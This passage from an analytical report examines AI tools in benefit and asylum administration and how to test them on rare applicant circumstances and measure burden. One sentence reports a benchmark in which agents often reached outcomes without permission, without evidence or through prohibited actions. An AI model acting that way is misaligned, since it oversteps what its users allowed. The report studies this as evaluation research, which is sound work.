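of those questions correctly, where r is their accuracy after a correct suggestion and w their accuracy after a wrong one. By the table's figures, a chatbot has to be right more than about 81% of the time to improve on unaided caseworkers on easy questions. On hard questions, 17% is enough.

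The same figures suggest that reviewers catch few errors on hard questions. A chatbot that Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. If a chatbot did that well on hard questions alone, caseworkers using it would get about 60% of them right. They would correct 13% of its mistakes and reject about a third of its correct answers.

That isn't a good reason to remove the caseworker. The experiment supplied every relevant fact, and people spent a median of less than 40 seconds on each question. More than a third failed an attention check. In real work, a caseworker can look up a rule, phone a colleague or ask the client about something nobody has mentioned. An agency that relies on reviewers to catch mistakes in unusual cases has to give them time to do this.

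The control group's scores determined which questions counted as hard, so some hard questions may have concerned common situations with confusing rules rather than rare ones. Four questions in each test came closer to unusual circumstances, because their answers depended on a combination of facts about the client. For example, an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability could not. Caseworkers found these questions harder than the rest, with or without a chatbot. When the researchers changed a client's age or gender in ways that didn't affect the right answer, accuracy stayed about the same.

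Experience with ordinary cases can give reviewers false confidence. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 60% of one unusual kind, which makes up 1% of the work. In five weeks, a caseworker who handles 50 cases a week will see more than 200 right answers and about one wrong answer on an unusual case. The caseworker may learn that this answer was wrong only if someone complains.

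Gosciak and colleagues propose showing caseworkers the exact policy text behind each chatbot suggestion, or a confidence score that matches the chatbot's real accuracy. They are more doubtful about general warnings, which can reduce trust in good advice as well as bad. They are now studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* summarises a study of US unemployment insurance that found automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. Complexity included claimants' circumstances as well as programme rules. The study did not test language models, which handle complexity differently from older software.

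### Britain's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The official who decides the claim gets the summary as well as the transcript. Asylum claims often depend on details of the applicant's life, so leaving a single fact out of the summary could matter a great deal.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which specialists checked every AI summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Decision-makers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. In a sample, the two groups' decisions passed quality checks at similar rates, and no reviewer blamed the tool for a failure.

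Specialists removed the bad summaries before decision-makers saw them, so the pilot didn't test whether decision-makers would have caught them. In a survey that only 26 users answered, 23% weren't fully confident in the remaining summaries. The summaries had no references to the transcript, so anyone who doubted a fact had to search the transcript for it. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test properly for effects on other groups.

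The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 and no longer has specialists check every summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate uses the number of asylum cases instead. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the calculation as 203 checked summaries divided by about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months.

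The specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries, or 22%. They gave a second review to 56 that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 of those failed again. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts these repeat failures at 15% of the whole sample.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standards may differ. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary just because information was missing. According to Illingworth, a summary now fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on this doesn't fail a summary by itself. The failure rate could therefore miss some summaries that leave out something important. People with unusual histories are at particular risk if the model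 drops details that don't fit a familiar kind of claim.

Checking so few summaries also makes rare problems hard to find. If one claimant in 500 is in a particular situation, about 140 of 70,000 claimants would be affected. A random sample of 203 would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

Ministers set out the Home Office's defence before the October report came out. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible said that officials can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first (Norris, 2026). Routine quality checks ask whether officials considered every document. According to Illingworth, the Home Office has no independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

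If officials read everything, they should catch many of the bad summaries. Illingworth doubts that they do read everything, because the 23 minutes saved are minutes they would have spent reading the transcript. That doesn't prove officials skip anything, since people can read a long story faster when they already know the outline. The Home Office has not published how often officials find a mistake in a summary. An inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, there would have been more than 10,000 to report. Many officials who notice a mistake may ignore the summary without reporting it, so the inbox is weak evidence of how many mistakes they miss.

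The claimant is the person most likely to spot a missing fact. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they can't see the summary of it, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that it used AI. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned warns that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data protection law.

### When the applicant has to find the mistake

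An appeal can correct a mistake that reviewers missed, but only if the person affected notices it and persists. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, a KFF Health News investigation that NPR also published in July 2026, describes how long this took one applicant.

Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare form of inflammatory arthritis, had gone back to work after eight years of illness. She lost her private insurance and applied for Medicaid in August 2025. She was eligible through Freedom to Work, a programme for disabled adults who have jobs.

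In September, the state denied Noon's application. Its notice gave the wrong income and stated that she wasn't disabled. Medicaid should count only half of some disabled people's earnings. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the state's eligibility system, Bridges, failed to identify Noon as disabled and so used the wrong formula, although the state already had the information it needed. The mistake made Noon appear to earn too much to qualify, even though she was eligible.

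When Noon phoned for help, the staff knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She takes eight medicines a day. For months she paid for them herself, not knowing whether each month would cost $50 or $500, and saw her doctor less often. The state approved her in January 2026, after repeated appeals. Noon, who describes herself as good with technology, said she had wanted to give up many times.

The investigation doesn't describe Bridges as AI, so the case is evidence about correcting automated decisions in general. Whether it reflects a wider fault is in dispute. The consulting firm Deloitte, which operates Bridges, says it found no anomalies that routinely deny Medicaid to disabled people, and the state says it knows of no widespread problem. Kolosova's organisation gets perhaps two or three calls a month about refusals from Freedom to Work. The number of calls can't show whether the problem is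 widespread, because people call only if they suspect a mistake and know where to find a lawyer.

Research on administrative burden has tended to overlook official errors, according to Widlak and Peeters. To correct the error in their case, Noon had to make phone calls, file appeals and find someone who understood the programme. The error also led to medical bills, fewer appointments and months of worry. These burdens can make each other worse, since someone who is ill and short of money has less energy for an appeal, and a slow appeal means more bills. Holler and Tarshish, in *Administrative burden in citizen-state encounters*, also identify waiting and communication breakdowns as triggers of burden, and Noon faced both.

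Errors are probably harder to correct for people with unusual circumstances, because front-line staff are less likely to know the rules for their cases. Getting an error corrected can also depend on knowing whom to contact. KFF Health News reported that lawyers in Florida often got Medicaid restored for eligible people by going straight to the state agency's general counsel, a route most residents don't know about.

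A successful appeal also leaves the system unchanged for the next person. In Texas, system errors removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, according to a GAO report cited by KFF Health News. Individual appeals are a very slow way to correct that many cases.

Michigan has also made a change that could help people who never complain. In 2024, a lobbyist for mental health services told the state that disabled people were losing full Medicaid and ending up in Plan First, which covers only family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025, Bridges has had to evaluate every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. The state says it did not make this change to correct a system error. Such changes don't necessarily reach other states, even when the same company runs their systems. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* lists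 errors affecting disabled people that recur in several states, including Tennessee and Michigan.

The legal scholar Ranchordás, whose work is discussed in a Jotwell review, would go further and move the burden of proof from the citizen to the public authority. She also wants authorities to have a duty to help people in exceptional circumstances. If the burden of proof had been on Michigan, it would have had to show that Noon wasn't disabled, and it might have found the records it already held while looking for evidence. The drawback is that agencies would sometimes pay people who don't qualify because the agencies couldn't prove in time that those people were ineligible.

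### Which cases should an AI system hand over?

Noon's appeal succeeded, but only after she had paid for her own medicine for months. Passing a case from an AI system to a person with the authority to resolve it (escalation) could prevent some of this harm if done before a refusal.

Low confidence is an obvious trigger for human review. The rule for deciding whether an agent should ask or guess applies here too, except that asking takes up staff time. But a system can be confident and wrong, so an agency also needs triggers that don't depend on confidence. These include a conflict between records (such as when an applicant reports a disability that the system doesn't show), an applicant who says the form doesn't fit, an answer that changes when the system repeats the task, and a decision that rests on a rarely used exception. An agency could also require a person to review every case before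 the system refuses or ends a benefit.

Language models may be poor at recognising when a case needs human judgement. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to test whether software could use caseworkers' notes to track families' progress. They used a locally run version of Llama 3.1 and a program that groups notes by topic. These tools could identify signs of progress or departures from a family's plan, but they failed to detect cases whose course called for a social worker's discretion, which is where staff most wanted help.

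Newer models may do better, but the result still favours fixed triggers, which work even if the model detects nothing unusual about a case. Michigan's Plan First rule is similar because Bridges must evaluate everyone for the other kinds of coverage, whether or not the system has recorded a disability.

Broader triggers for human review catch more cases but also produce more false alarms. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 applications need a person's judgement, and that a system flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Staff will receive 400 cases that need their judgement and 950 that don't, and the system will miss the other 100. If staff have time for only 500 of the flagged cases and pick them at random, they will review about 148 of the 500 that needed their judgement.

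### What the next person needs to know

No published study appears to have tested what an AI system should tell an official when handing over a benefit case, but the failures above suggest what would be useful. For the care worker, the handover might explain that she lives with her son and her aunt, and that she says she buys and cooks food separately. It would add that the lease and the electricity bill are in her aunt's name, that she has no other proof of address, and that her documents are due on Friday. The official would then know to decide by Friday whether a letter from the aunt is enough.

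The handover should also link each statement to the care worker's words or to a document. The Home Office's pilot summaries lacked these links. A list of the questions she has already answered would save her from explaining her kitchen again. The handover should also tell the official if she is at risk of going without food or medicine.

It is harder to decide whether to show officials the system's recommendation. In the Los Angeles experiment, wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy on easy questions, but correct ones tripled it on hard questions. An agency could ask officials to record their own view before they see the recommendation, which would at least show where the two differ. Gosciak and colleagues didn't test this, since their caseworkers saw each suggestion alongside the question. When an official has never used a rule, its text may be more useful than either the official's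 view or the system's recommendation.

### Time and authority

A good handover still fails if the person who receives it can't act on it. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, describes an example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana stopped having experienced caseworkers interview people in person for Medicaid and SNAP, and used online forms and a call centre instead. The new staff lacked the experience to judge complex calls and couldn't keep up with millions of pages of documents. Refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

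Indiana's system predated today's language models, but an AI system handling simple cases could create a similar problem. Staff would receive a steady supply of difficult cases, and new employees would have fewer easy ones to learn from. Many offices are already understaffed. The Roosevelt Institute reports that eligibility workers had some of the highest vacancy rates in government after the pandemic, and cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way.

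Staff also need the power to change the result. A call-centre worker might understand the care worker's living arrangements, but if they can't correct the household size in the system, they can only transfer her to someone else. Whoever receives an escalated case should be able to accept another kind of proof, overrule a wrong entry and extend a deadline while they decide. In SNAP, the payment error rate gives states a financial reason to be wary of granting these powers.

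## How can rare situations be sampled for testing?

An agency can prepare for the cases its AI system gets wrong only if it finds them during testing. A random sample of real applications that is small enough to test will include very few from people with any one rare circumstance.

### Why random samples miss rare cases

Suppose 1 applicant in 200 has only one name. A random sample of 1,000 applications would contain about five such people. If the system fails 10% of all applicants with one name, it has a 59% chance of handling all five correctly, and the tester would not notice the problem. If it fails one of the five, the true failure rate could be anything from under 1% to about 70%.

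If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n cases in a row all go well is

(1 − f)^n.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate f is below 5%, a tester needs 59 cases, or about 60, with no failures. A system that fails 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048. If 1 in 200 people has only one name, finding 60 of them takes about 12,000 random draws.

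Sixty is also a minimum, because if one case fails, the tester needs 93 in total to make the same claim. A system with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 cases without a failure, so many good systems would not pass such a short test.

Large official samples can also contain too few rare cases. *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (Ward and Monkovic, 2026) describes American SNAP recipients using a national sample of 44,891 households. A condition that affects 1 household in 200 would appear in about 224 of them. But SNAP rules differ between states, and only 883 of the sampled households are in California, where about four would have the condition.

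### Testing more of the unusual cases

If the agency's records show who has only one name, a tester can draw 60 people from that list and skip the other 11,940. With stratified sampling, the tester can do this for several groups at once by dividing applicants into groups, sampling the small groups at a higher rate than the large ones, and correcting for this when calculating the overall result.

Suppose that 90% of applicants have ordinary circumstances, 8% have one complication and 2% have several. The system fails 2%, 10% and 40% of these groups. The overall failure rate is

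0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.4%.

The system is right 96.6% of the time overall but fails two in five people in the smallest group. The table compares two ways of choosing 1,000 test cases and gives the 95% margin of error for each group in percentage points.

| Share of applicants | Failure rate | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 900 cases (±0.9) | 400 cases (±1.4) |
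| 8% | 10% | 80 cases (±6.6) | 300 cases (±3.4) |
| 2% | 40% | 20 cases (±21) | 300 cases (±5.5) |
| Everyone | 3.4% | 1,000 cases (±1.1) | 1,000 cases (±1.3) |

In the stratified sample, the system would fail about 158 of the 1,000 cases, or 15.8%. This overstates the failure rate for the whole caseload because the sample has a larger share of unusual people. To correct for this, the tester weights each case by its group's share of applicants divided by that group's share of the sample. An ordinary case counts 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 times, and a case from the smallest group counts 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07 times. The weighted total is 34 failures per 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 3.4%.

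Stratifying makes the overall figure slightly less precise in this example, but it reduces the margin of error for the smallest group from 21 points to about 5. If nobody knows how large that group is, the tester can't calculate an overall rate but can still report that the system fails about 40% of the group's members.

SNAP's national sample shows the drawbacks of this. States with few recipients still have to review several hundred households, so Alaska contributed 546 to the final data, not far short of California's 883. For national estimates, Ward and Monkovic put the typical standard error at 1.66 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. By that measure, the 44,891 households give national estimates about as precise as a simple random sample of 16,300 would. The weights also have to be right. The August 2026 version of the report replaced one from May to correct two weighting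 variables, which meant updating every table of weighted estimates for the year.

Stratified sampling works only if the tester can tell who belongs in which group. The care worker's application may have no field for whose name is on the lease. In that case, the tester could ask a large random sample of applicants a few short questions, such as whether they have a bill in their own name, and run the full test only on those with unusual answers.

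### Whom does each source of cases leave out?

Surveys are useful because they include people who have never applied for anything. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, a test of how well AI models calculate taxes and benefits, takes its American households from an enhanced version of the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. A program that encodes the 2026 rules supplies the correct answers, so testers can check thousands of cases with little effort. But household surveys tend to miss people who have no settled address or don't respond. They also rarely record the details that cause trouble with an application, such as who pays for the groceries. And the program can't supply the right answer for a circumstance it doesn't represent.

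SNAP's quality-control records contain real cases that state auditors have checked thoroughly. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, explains that the auditors re-examine each sampled household's file, interview its members again and collect new information. For every error, they record which part of the case was wrong and how the mistake happened. A tester can therefore see, for example, that a caseworker ignored housing costs the household had reported.

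These records leave out some households. In the 2024 data that Ward and Monkovic used, auditors couldn't complete 6,332 of the 52,750 reviews (12%), for reasons such as the household not cooperating or the auditors being unable to find it. The public file also omits 1,443 households that auditors found ineligible or not entitled to any payment, and 84 whose records contained contradictions that nobody could resolve. People who move often or whose papers conflict are probably overrepresented among the missing households.

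Researchers may then remove more unusual households to make the data easier to use. Chohlas-Wood simulated whether AI could help staff find payment errors, and set aside 9.5% of the households in the public data because they had special benefit calculations or incomplete or inconsistent records. Chohlas-Wood added them back when calculating total errors, so excluding them was reasonable for comparing costs, but they might be the households that matter in a test of unusual cases. The simulation also gave every detectable error the same 80% chance of being flagged, so it can't show whether AI would miss more errors in unusual cases.

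A larger gap is that the public file includes only people who were already receiving SNAP. States review a separate sample of refusals, terminations and suspensions, but eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* excludes anyone who withdrew an application before the agency decided it. If a chatbot persuaded the care worker to withdraw hers, she wouldn't appear in either sample. The regulation also excludes cases that closed because the certification period ended, which probably leaves out many people like the San Francisco households who missed their renewal interviews. The main sample also omits households that keep their benefits while they appeal a cut.

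The reviews of refusals are still a promising place to look for wrongful denials. According to the *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports* from USDA's Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), 44.52% of the actions reviewed in 2023 had an error. FNS explains that this figure includes unclear notices, late notices and mistakes in procedure as well as wrong decisions, so a tester would have to pick out the cases where the decision itself was wrong.

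Appeals provide a fuller description of the person's situation and a ruling on it. The West Virginia custody case would make a good test because the father's account was plausible but left out the fact that decided the case. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) drew its cases from California's public registry of hearing decisions. But appeals leave out people who didn't notice the mistake or who lacked Marie Noon's persistence. Complaints are easier to make, but they also depend on someone noticing a problem and usually lack a verified answer.

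Caseworkers and advocates can describe circumstances that no database records. They may also know which official instruction doesn't work, as did the legal aid expert who told Propel about in-person interviews. Their accounts are useful for finding situations to test but not for estimating how common those situations are, because people remember striking cases and because caseworkers and advocates hear mostly from those who look for help.

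Most of these sources miss people who gave up before leaving a useful record. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP through call centres, points out that many people refused because of missed interviews or application errors are eligible. It also describes a judge's ruling that a state had broken SNAP's rules by relying on an inadequate automated phone system and understaffed offices for interviews. At best, a call that never connects leaves a number in a phone log, with no information about the caller's family or documents.

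Testers can find some of these people by comparing programmes' records, as the Pennsylvania trial did with Medicaid and SNAP. An agency could invite a sample of them to try its chatbot, or ask them where they had stopped. Food banks and schools might help it reach others who aren't in any programme's records.

### How Gosciak and colleagues built 770 questions

The questions in the Los Angeles caseworker experiment came from a larger set based on SNAP's recorded errors. Gosciak and colleagues built a tool to show which errors occurred most often in quality-control data from 2017 to 2022. They kept only agency mistakes, such as ignoring something an applicant had reported, and used a frequency threshold (for example, more than 200 instances) to select the most significant ones.

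They then checked which groups each error affected most, comparing people by employment, age, disability and homelessness. Mistakes about medical deductions, for instance, mainly affected disabled people and those over 60. The researchers gave GPT-4 each combination of what was wrong and how it went wrong, along with sample questions, and had it write five multiple-choice questions. One sample question asked whether a full-time student with a three-year-old could be part of a SNAP household. She could, because caring for a child under six exempts her from the student rule.

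Former SNAP quality-control auditors reviewed the results. When GPT-4 wrote poor questions about an error, they added better examples to its instructions. According to the page for the published dataset, *SNAP_scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, the auditors picked the final questions from more than 3,400, edited them and had at least two people check every answer. The researchers released 500 questions and held back 270 for anyone worried that a model had been trained on the public ones.

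Each question comes with a card showing the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability and employment. The dataset marks which of these can change without affecting the right answer, so testers can generate thousands of variants. Two variants that the rules treat alike form an equivalent pair. If a system answers them differently, it is reacting to something irrelevant. In 25 of the 770 questions, the right answer depends on a particular combination of the client's characteristics.

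This procedure works well for finding mistakes that officials make often, but it filters out many rare ones. Suppose the records covered 200,000 households. A condition affecting 1 in 200 would appear in 1,000 of them. If officials made the same mistake in a tenth of those cases, that would produce only 100 errors, too few to pass a threshold of 200. The researchers also left out mistakes by applicants, who may have misunderstood a confusing form. Only three of the 89 questions in the experiment had a version in which the client's household included both citizens and ineligible noncitizens.

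A tester interested in unusual circumstances could use the same procedure but start with the errors below the threshold. Some of these would be data-entry mistakes or one-off events, so the tester would have to judge which ones could happen again.

### Covering combinations of circumstances

Testers who have a good list of rare circumstances still need to account for how they combine. If a tester describes applicants by ten attributes, such as type of name, immigration status and proof of address, and each has four possible values, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, needs far fewer tests because it covers every combination of values for only a few attributes at a time. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, calls such a set of tests a covering array.

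A small example shows how it works. Three yes-or-no attributes produce eight possible applicants, but these four contain every pair of answers:

| Applicant | Has only one name | Lease in a relative's name | Shares a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Ten attributes with four possible values each form 45 pairs of columns, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. One applicant covers 45 of them, so at least 16 applicants are needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough. Experts could work out the right answer for each of these by hand, which they could not do for a million.

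Testing fewer cases works only if failures have simple causes. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that most failures in software testing come from interactions between only a few parameters. But some benefit rules depend on more than two facts, and SNAP's separate-household exception for older disabled people depends on at least four. Nobody in the table has only one name, a lease in a relative's name and a shared kitchen, so the tests would miss a problem that occurs only when all three are present.

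Any three of the ten attributes have 4^3 = 64 possible combinations of values, so a set of 30 applicants would contain fewer than half of them. Covering all three-way combinations takes at least 64 applicants, and covering all four-way combinations takes at least 256. A sensible compromise is to cover every pair and then add cases for any rule known to depend on more than two facts.

The guarantee also depends on how testers divide the inputs into attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) shows for models that answer questions about images. If a tester makes "no lease" and "no birth certificate" two values of one attribute called "missing documents", a test case can include either but never both. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adds that continuous quantities must be split into ranges. For SNAP, the splits should fall at the limits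 in the rules, such as 165% of the poverty line, because a range that straddles a limit could contain both eligible and ineligible people.

Some combinations are also impossible, such as a six-year-old with a retirement pension, and the tester has to exclude these. A language model may answer the same case differently each time, so one correct answer isn't enough to show that it handles the case reliably. If the model fails on a combination 20% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it about 11% of the time.

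When a case fails, the tester can change one attribute at a time to find the cause. But if the system fails 6 of the 30 test applicants in a covering array, that doesn't mean it fails 20% of real applicants, because the tester chose the test applicants to differ from one another, regardless of how common their circumstances are.

### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to test next, instead of spreading tests evenly as covering arrays do. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search to test three relatively small language models on school maths problems. They turned each problem into a template with interchangeable names and numbers, which produced about 100,000 versions.

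The models' mistakes were concentrated in a few versions of each problem. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a recipe problem, 86% of the mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math came when the ratio of sugar to water had a 1 for the water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. An ordinary random test might have included few of these versions, or testers might have dismissed the failures as bad luck.

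The search starts by choosing every value equally often. After each round, it becomes more likely to choose values that appeared in failures, so the tests gradually concentrate on situations where failures occur. A benefit office could do the same with invented applicants. If its service failed several applicants with foreign birth certificates, the next round would include more of them, with different families and incomes.

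The share of tests that fail in such a search doesn't measure how often the system fails applicants overall. Suppose 1% of applicants have a foreign birth certificate, and the system fails 40% of them and 1% of everyone else. The true failure rate is 1.39%, but if the search draws half its cases from the group with foreign certificates, about 20.5% of its tests will fail. The longer a search concentrates on weak points, the higher this share will be, even if the system hasn't changed.

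Kim and colleagues recover the true rate by weighting each case by P/Q, where P is its probability in the population and Q is its probability in the search. Here, cases with a foreign certificate have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the rest have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimate is then

0.5 × 40% × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1% × 1.98 = 1.39%.

This uses the same correction as stratified sampling, but the search determines where to concentrate the samples. For one model and problem, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to produce an equally precise estimate. For another, the reduction was only about 3.7 times.

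A benefit office would find the weighting harder. In the maths study, every version of a problem was equally likely by design, so the researchers knew the probability of each version, P, exactly. Nobody knows how many applicants have a foreign birth certificate, an irregular income and a shared kitchen. Without such figures, the office can use the search to find problems to fix, but not to calculate a reliable failure rate.

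A search can also miss a weakness if its early rounds find no failures to guide the later ones. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of models and problems with too few failures to measure. They also mixed some ordinary sampling into the search so that it never completely ignored any part of the range. A computer can immediately check the answers to their maths problems. A search through thousands of benefit applicants would need a program like PolicyEngine's to check the answers, and would be limited to the rules in that program.

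Other recent methods deal with a different kind of rarity, where a model usually answers a question well but occasionally gives a very bad answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated how often models would respond harmfully to particular requests. It sampled more of the dangerous responses and reweighted them, which gave reliable estimates from 1,000 samples instead of the 10,000 that plain sampling took. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) got a similar benefit by devoting more runs to unfinished answers that seemed to be heading towards failure.

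These methods could estimate how often a chatbot would wrongly tell the care worker not to apply, even if it did so only once in thousands of conversations. But they can't help a tester think of testing a case like hers. Liu and colleagues' method also uses signals from inside the model, which an agency that rents a commercial chatbot may not be able to see.

### Can a language model invent the applicants?

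Language models can invent thousands of people at almost no cost and without exposing anyone's private records. But these people tend to be typical unless the instructions prevent it. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the full range of possible people instead of reproducing the average, which should make unusual opinions and behaviour more likely to appear. It recommends using invented people alongside human participants, not as replacements for them.

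Matching the invented people to census figures makes the group more realistic, but like random sampling, it can miss rare situations. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help that nobody asked for, took the first 50 people from a set generated to match the US population by age, sex, education, occupation and location. A group of 50 has only a 22% chance of including anyone with a condition that affects 1 person in 200. The assistants learned about these people only from what they revealed in conversation, which is realistic, and a benefit test could do the same.

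Much of the work on simulated users focuses on people's behavior rather than their circumstances. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) used eight profiles, including "error-prone", "budget-conscious" and "tech-savvy", in 64,698 conversations. None is defined by a family arrangement or legal status. One invented customer in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) is an anxious young man who types with one hand on a crowded train and is slow to share information. He could be a good test of whether an agent asks clear questions, but his anxiety wouldn't change what he was entitled to if he applied for SNAP.

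A model playing an invented person also has to stay in character. If a tester tells it to play someone with no lease, it may describe the problem convincingly and then supply a lease when the agent asks for one. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests for this kind of lapse with 2,460 tasks and 867 traits. It scores what the model does on a website or computer, not how well the model describes its character. Testers of a benefits service could similarly check which documents the simulated applicant uploaded and whether every answer matched the facts it was given.

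Models are therefore more useful for writing an applicant's words than for deciding the applicant's circumstances. Testers can take the circumstances from appeals, caseworkers or a covering array, and have an expert confirm the right answer. A model can then describe the same situation in many ways, such as a hurried text message or a long letter in imperfect English. The expert has to read these versions too, because a careless rewrite could change "I buy my own food" to "we buy our own food", which would change the size of the care worker's household.

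Before relying on invented applicants, an agency should compare them with real people in similar circumstances. If real grandmothers raising grandchildren often leave out how the children came to live with them, but the simulated ones always explain it, the test will make the system look better than it is. Even a few dozen real conversations could reveal that difference, and they might also reveal circumstances that neither the experts nor the model included.

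## How should a test measure burden as well as accuracy?

A tester who has realistic applicants must then decide what to record about them. Suppose a state approves both the care worker and her neighbour, who are equally entitled to SNAP. The neighbour, whose lease is in her own name, needs 12 exchanges with the agency's chatbot and two documents. The care worker needs 31 exchanges and six documents. The system would still get full marks on a test of accuracy, because both decisions are correct.

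Some of the extra work may be unavoidable, because the care worker has to prove her address in another way. To separate this work from waste, a tester can ask an expert for the minimum each case requires. If the minimum is 10 exchanges and two documents for the neighbour, and 16 exchanges and three documents for the care worker, then the system added two exchanges to the neighbour's case and 15 exchanges and three documents to the care worker's. The rest of the difference between the two cases comes from the rules, so a better chatbot can't remove it.

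Evidence from customer service suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to how people experience a service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers who wanted to change a flight or return goods, and then rate the AI agent that served them. An automatic check recorded whether the agent had left the company's database in the right state. People rated the agent's efficiency almost the same whether it passed or failed. They also judged a third of the passing conversations to be failures or only partial successes. Later audits found errors in some of the tasks and checks, which may explain part of the mismatch.

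A test that scores only outcomes can also miss what an agent did to reach them. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gives agents 47 patient-advocacy problems based on real cases. It checks whether the agent had permission for what it did, gave the necessary evidence and avoided prohibited actions. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcome in 81.6% of its runs but passed every check in only 52.5%.

### Measures for each kind of cost

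The Better Government Lab at Georgetown University developed a validated three-question scale for measuring burden and tested it with SNAP users. The questions cover how hard it was to find information, how hard the paperwork, proofs and interviews were, and how frustrated the person felt. According to Digital Government Hub's *Administrative Burden Scale*, this scale explains differences related to inequality better than the federal government's existing customer-experience questions. The scale in *Development of a scale to measure perceived administrative burden* also covers people who have never used a programme, so it is better suited to studying public opinion than to testing a service.

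A survey can show that people struggled, but not which request caused the trouble. To find that out, a tester has to count events in the record of each conversation. In the table, "established" means researchers have already used the measure. "Proposed" means the measure follows from research on burdens, but no published study appears to have validated it for AI benefit services.

| Cost | Measure | Status |
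|---|---|---|
| Learning | Users' rating of how hard it was to find information | Established |
| Learning | Questions the system left unanswered | Proposed |
| Compliance | Users' rating of the paperwork | Established |
| Compliance | Time and number of exchanges | Established |
| Compliance | Needless documents | Proposed |
| Compliance | Repeated explanations | Proposed |
| Psychological | Users' rating of their frustration | Established |
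| Psychological | Accusatory wording | Proposed |
| All three | Share of real applicants who give up | Established |
| All three | Share of simulated applicants who give up | Proposed |

The proposed measures need strict definitions, or testers will count different things. A question is unanswered if the system neither answers it nor tells the person who can. A document, such as a second proof of identity, is needless if it proves something the agency has already verified or doesn't have to verify. If the care worker explains her kitchen to a chatbot, then on a form and then to a call centre, that counts as two repeated explanations.

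Accusatory wording is harder to define. "You did not disclose your aunt's income" implies that the care worker hid something, when the chatbot could get the relevant fact by asking "Do you and your aunt buy food together?" Several people could mark accusatory sentences without seeing the applicant's name or background, and the tester could check how often they agree. The tester should count perjury warnings separately, because the law requires them.

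A tester should count words as well as exchanges, because reading takes time too. In the sample conversation about Missouri payment cards, the model that Vals AI tested answered a one-sentence question with well over 500 words and a list of eight sources. A rubric can encourage such long answers, since they have more chances to meet each criterion.

It is tempting to combine accuracy and burden in one score. Toles and colleagues did so in their test of New York benefits, using

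100F / (T/100 + 1),

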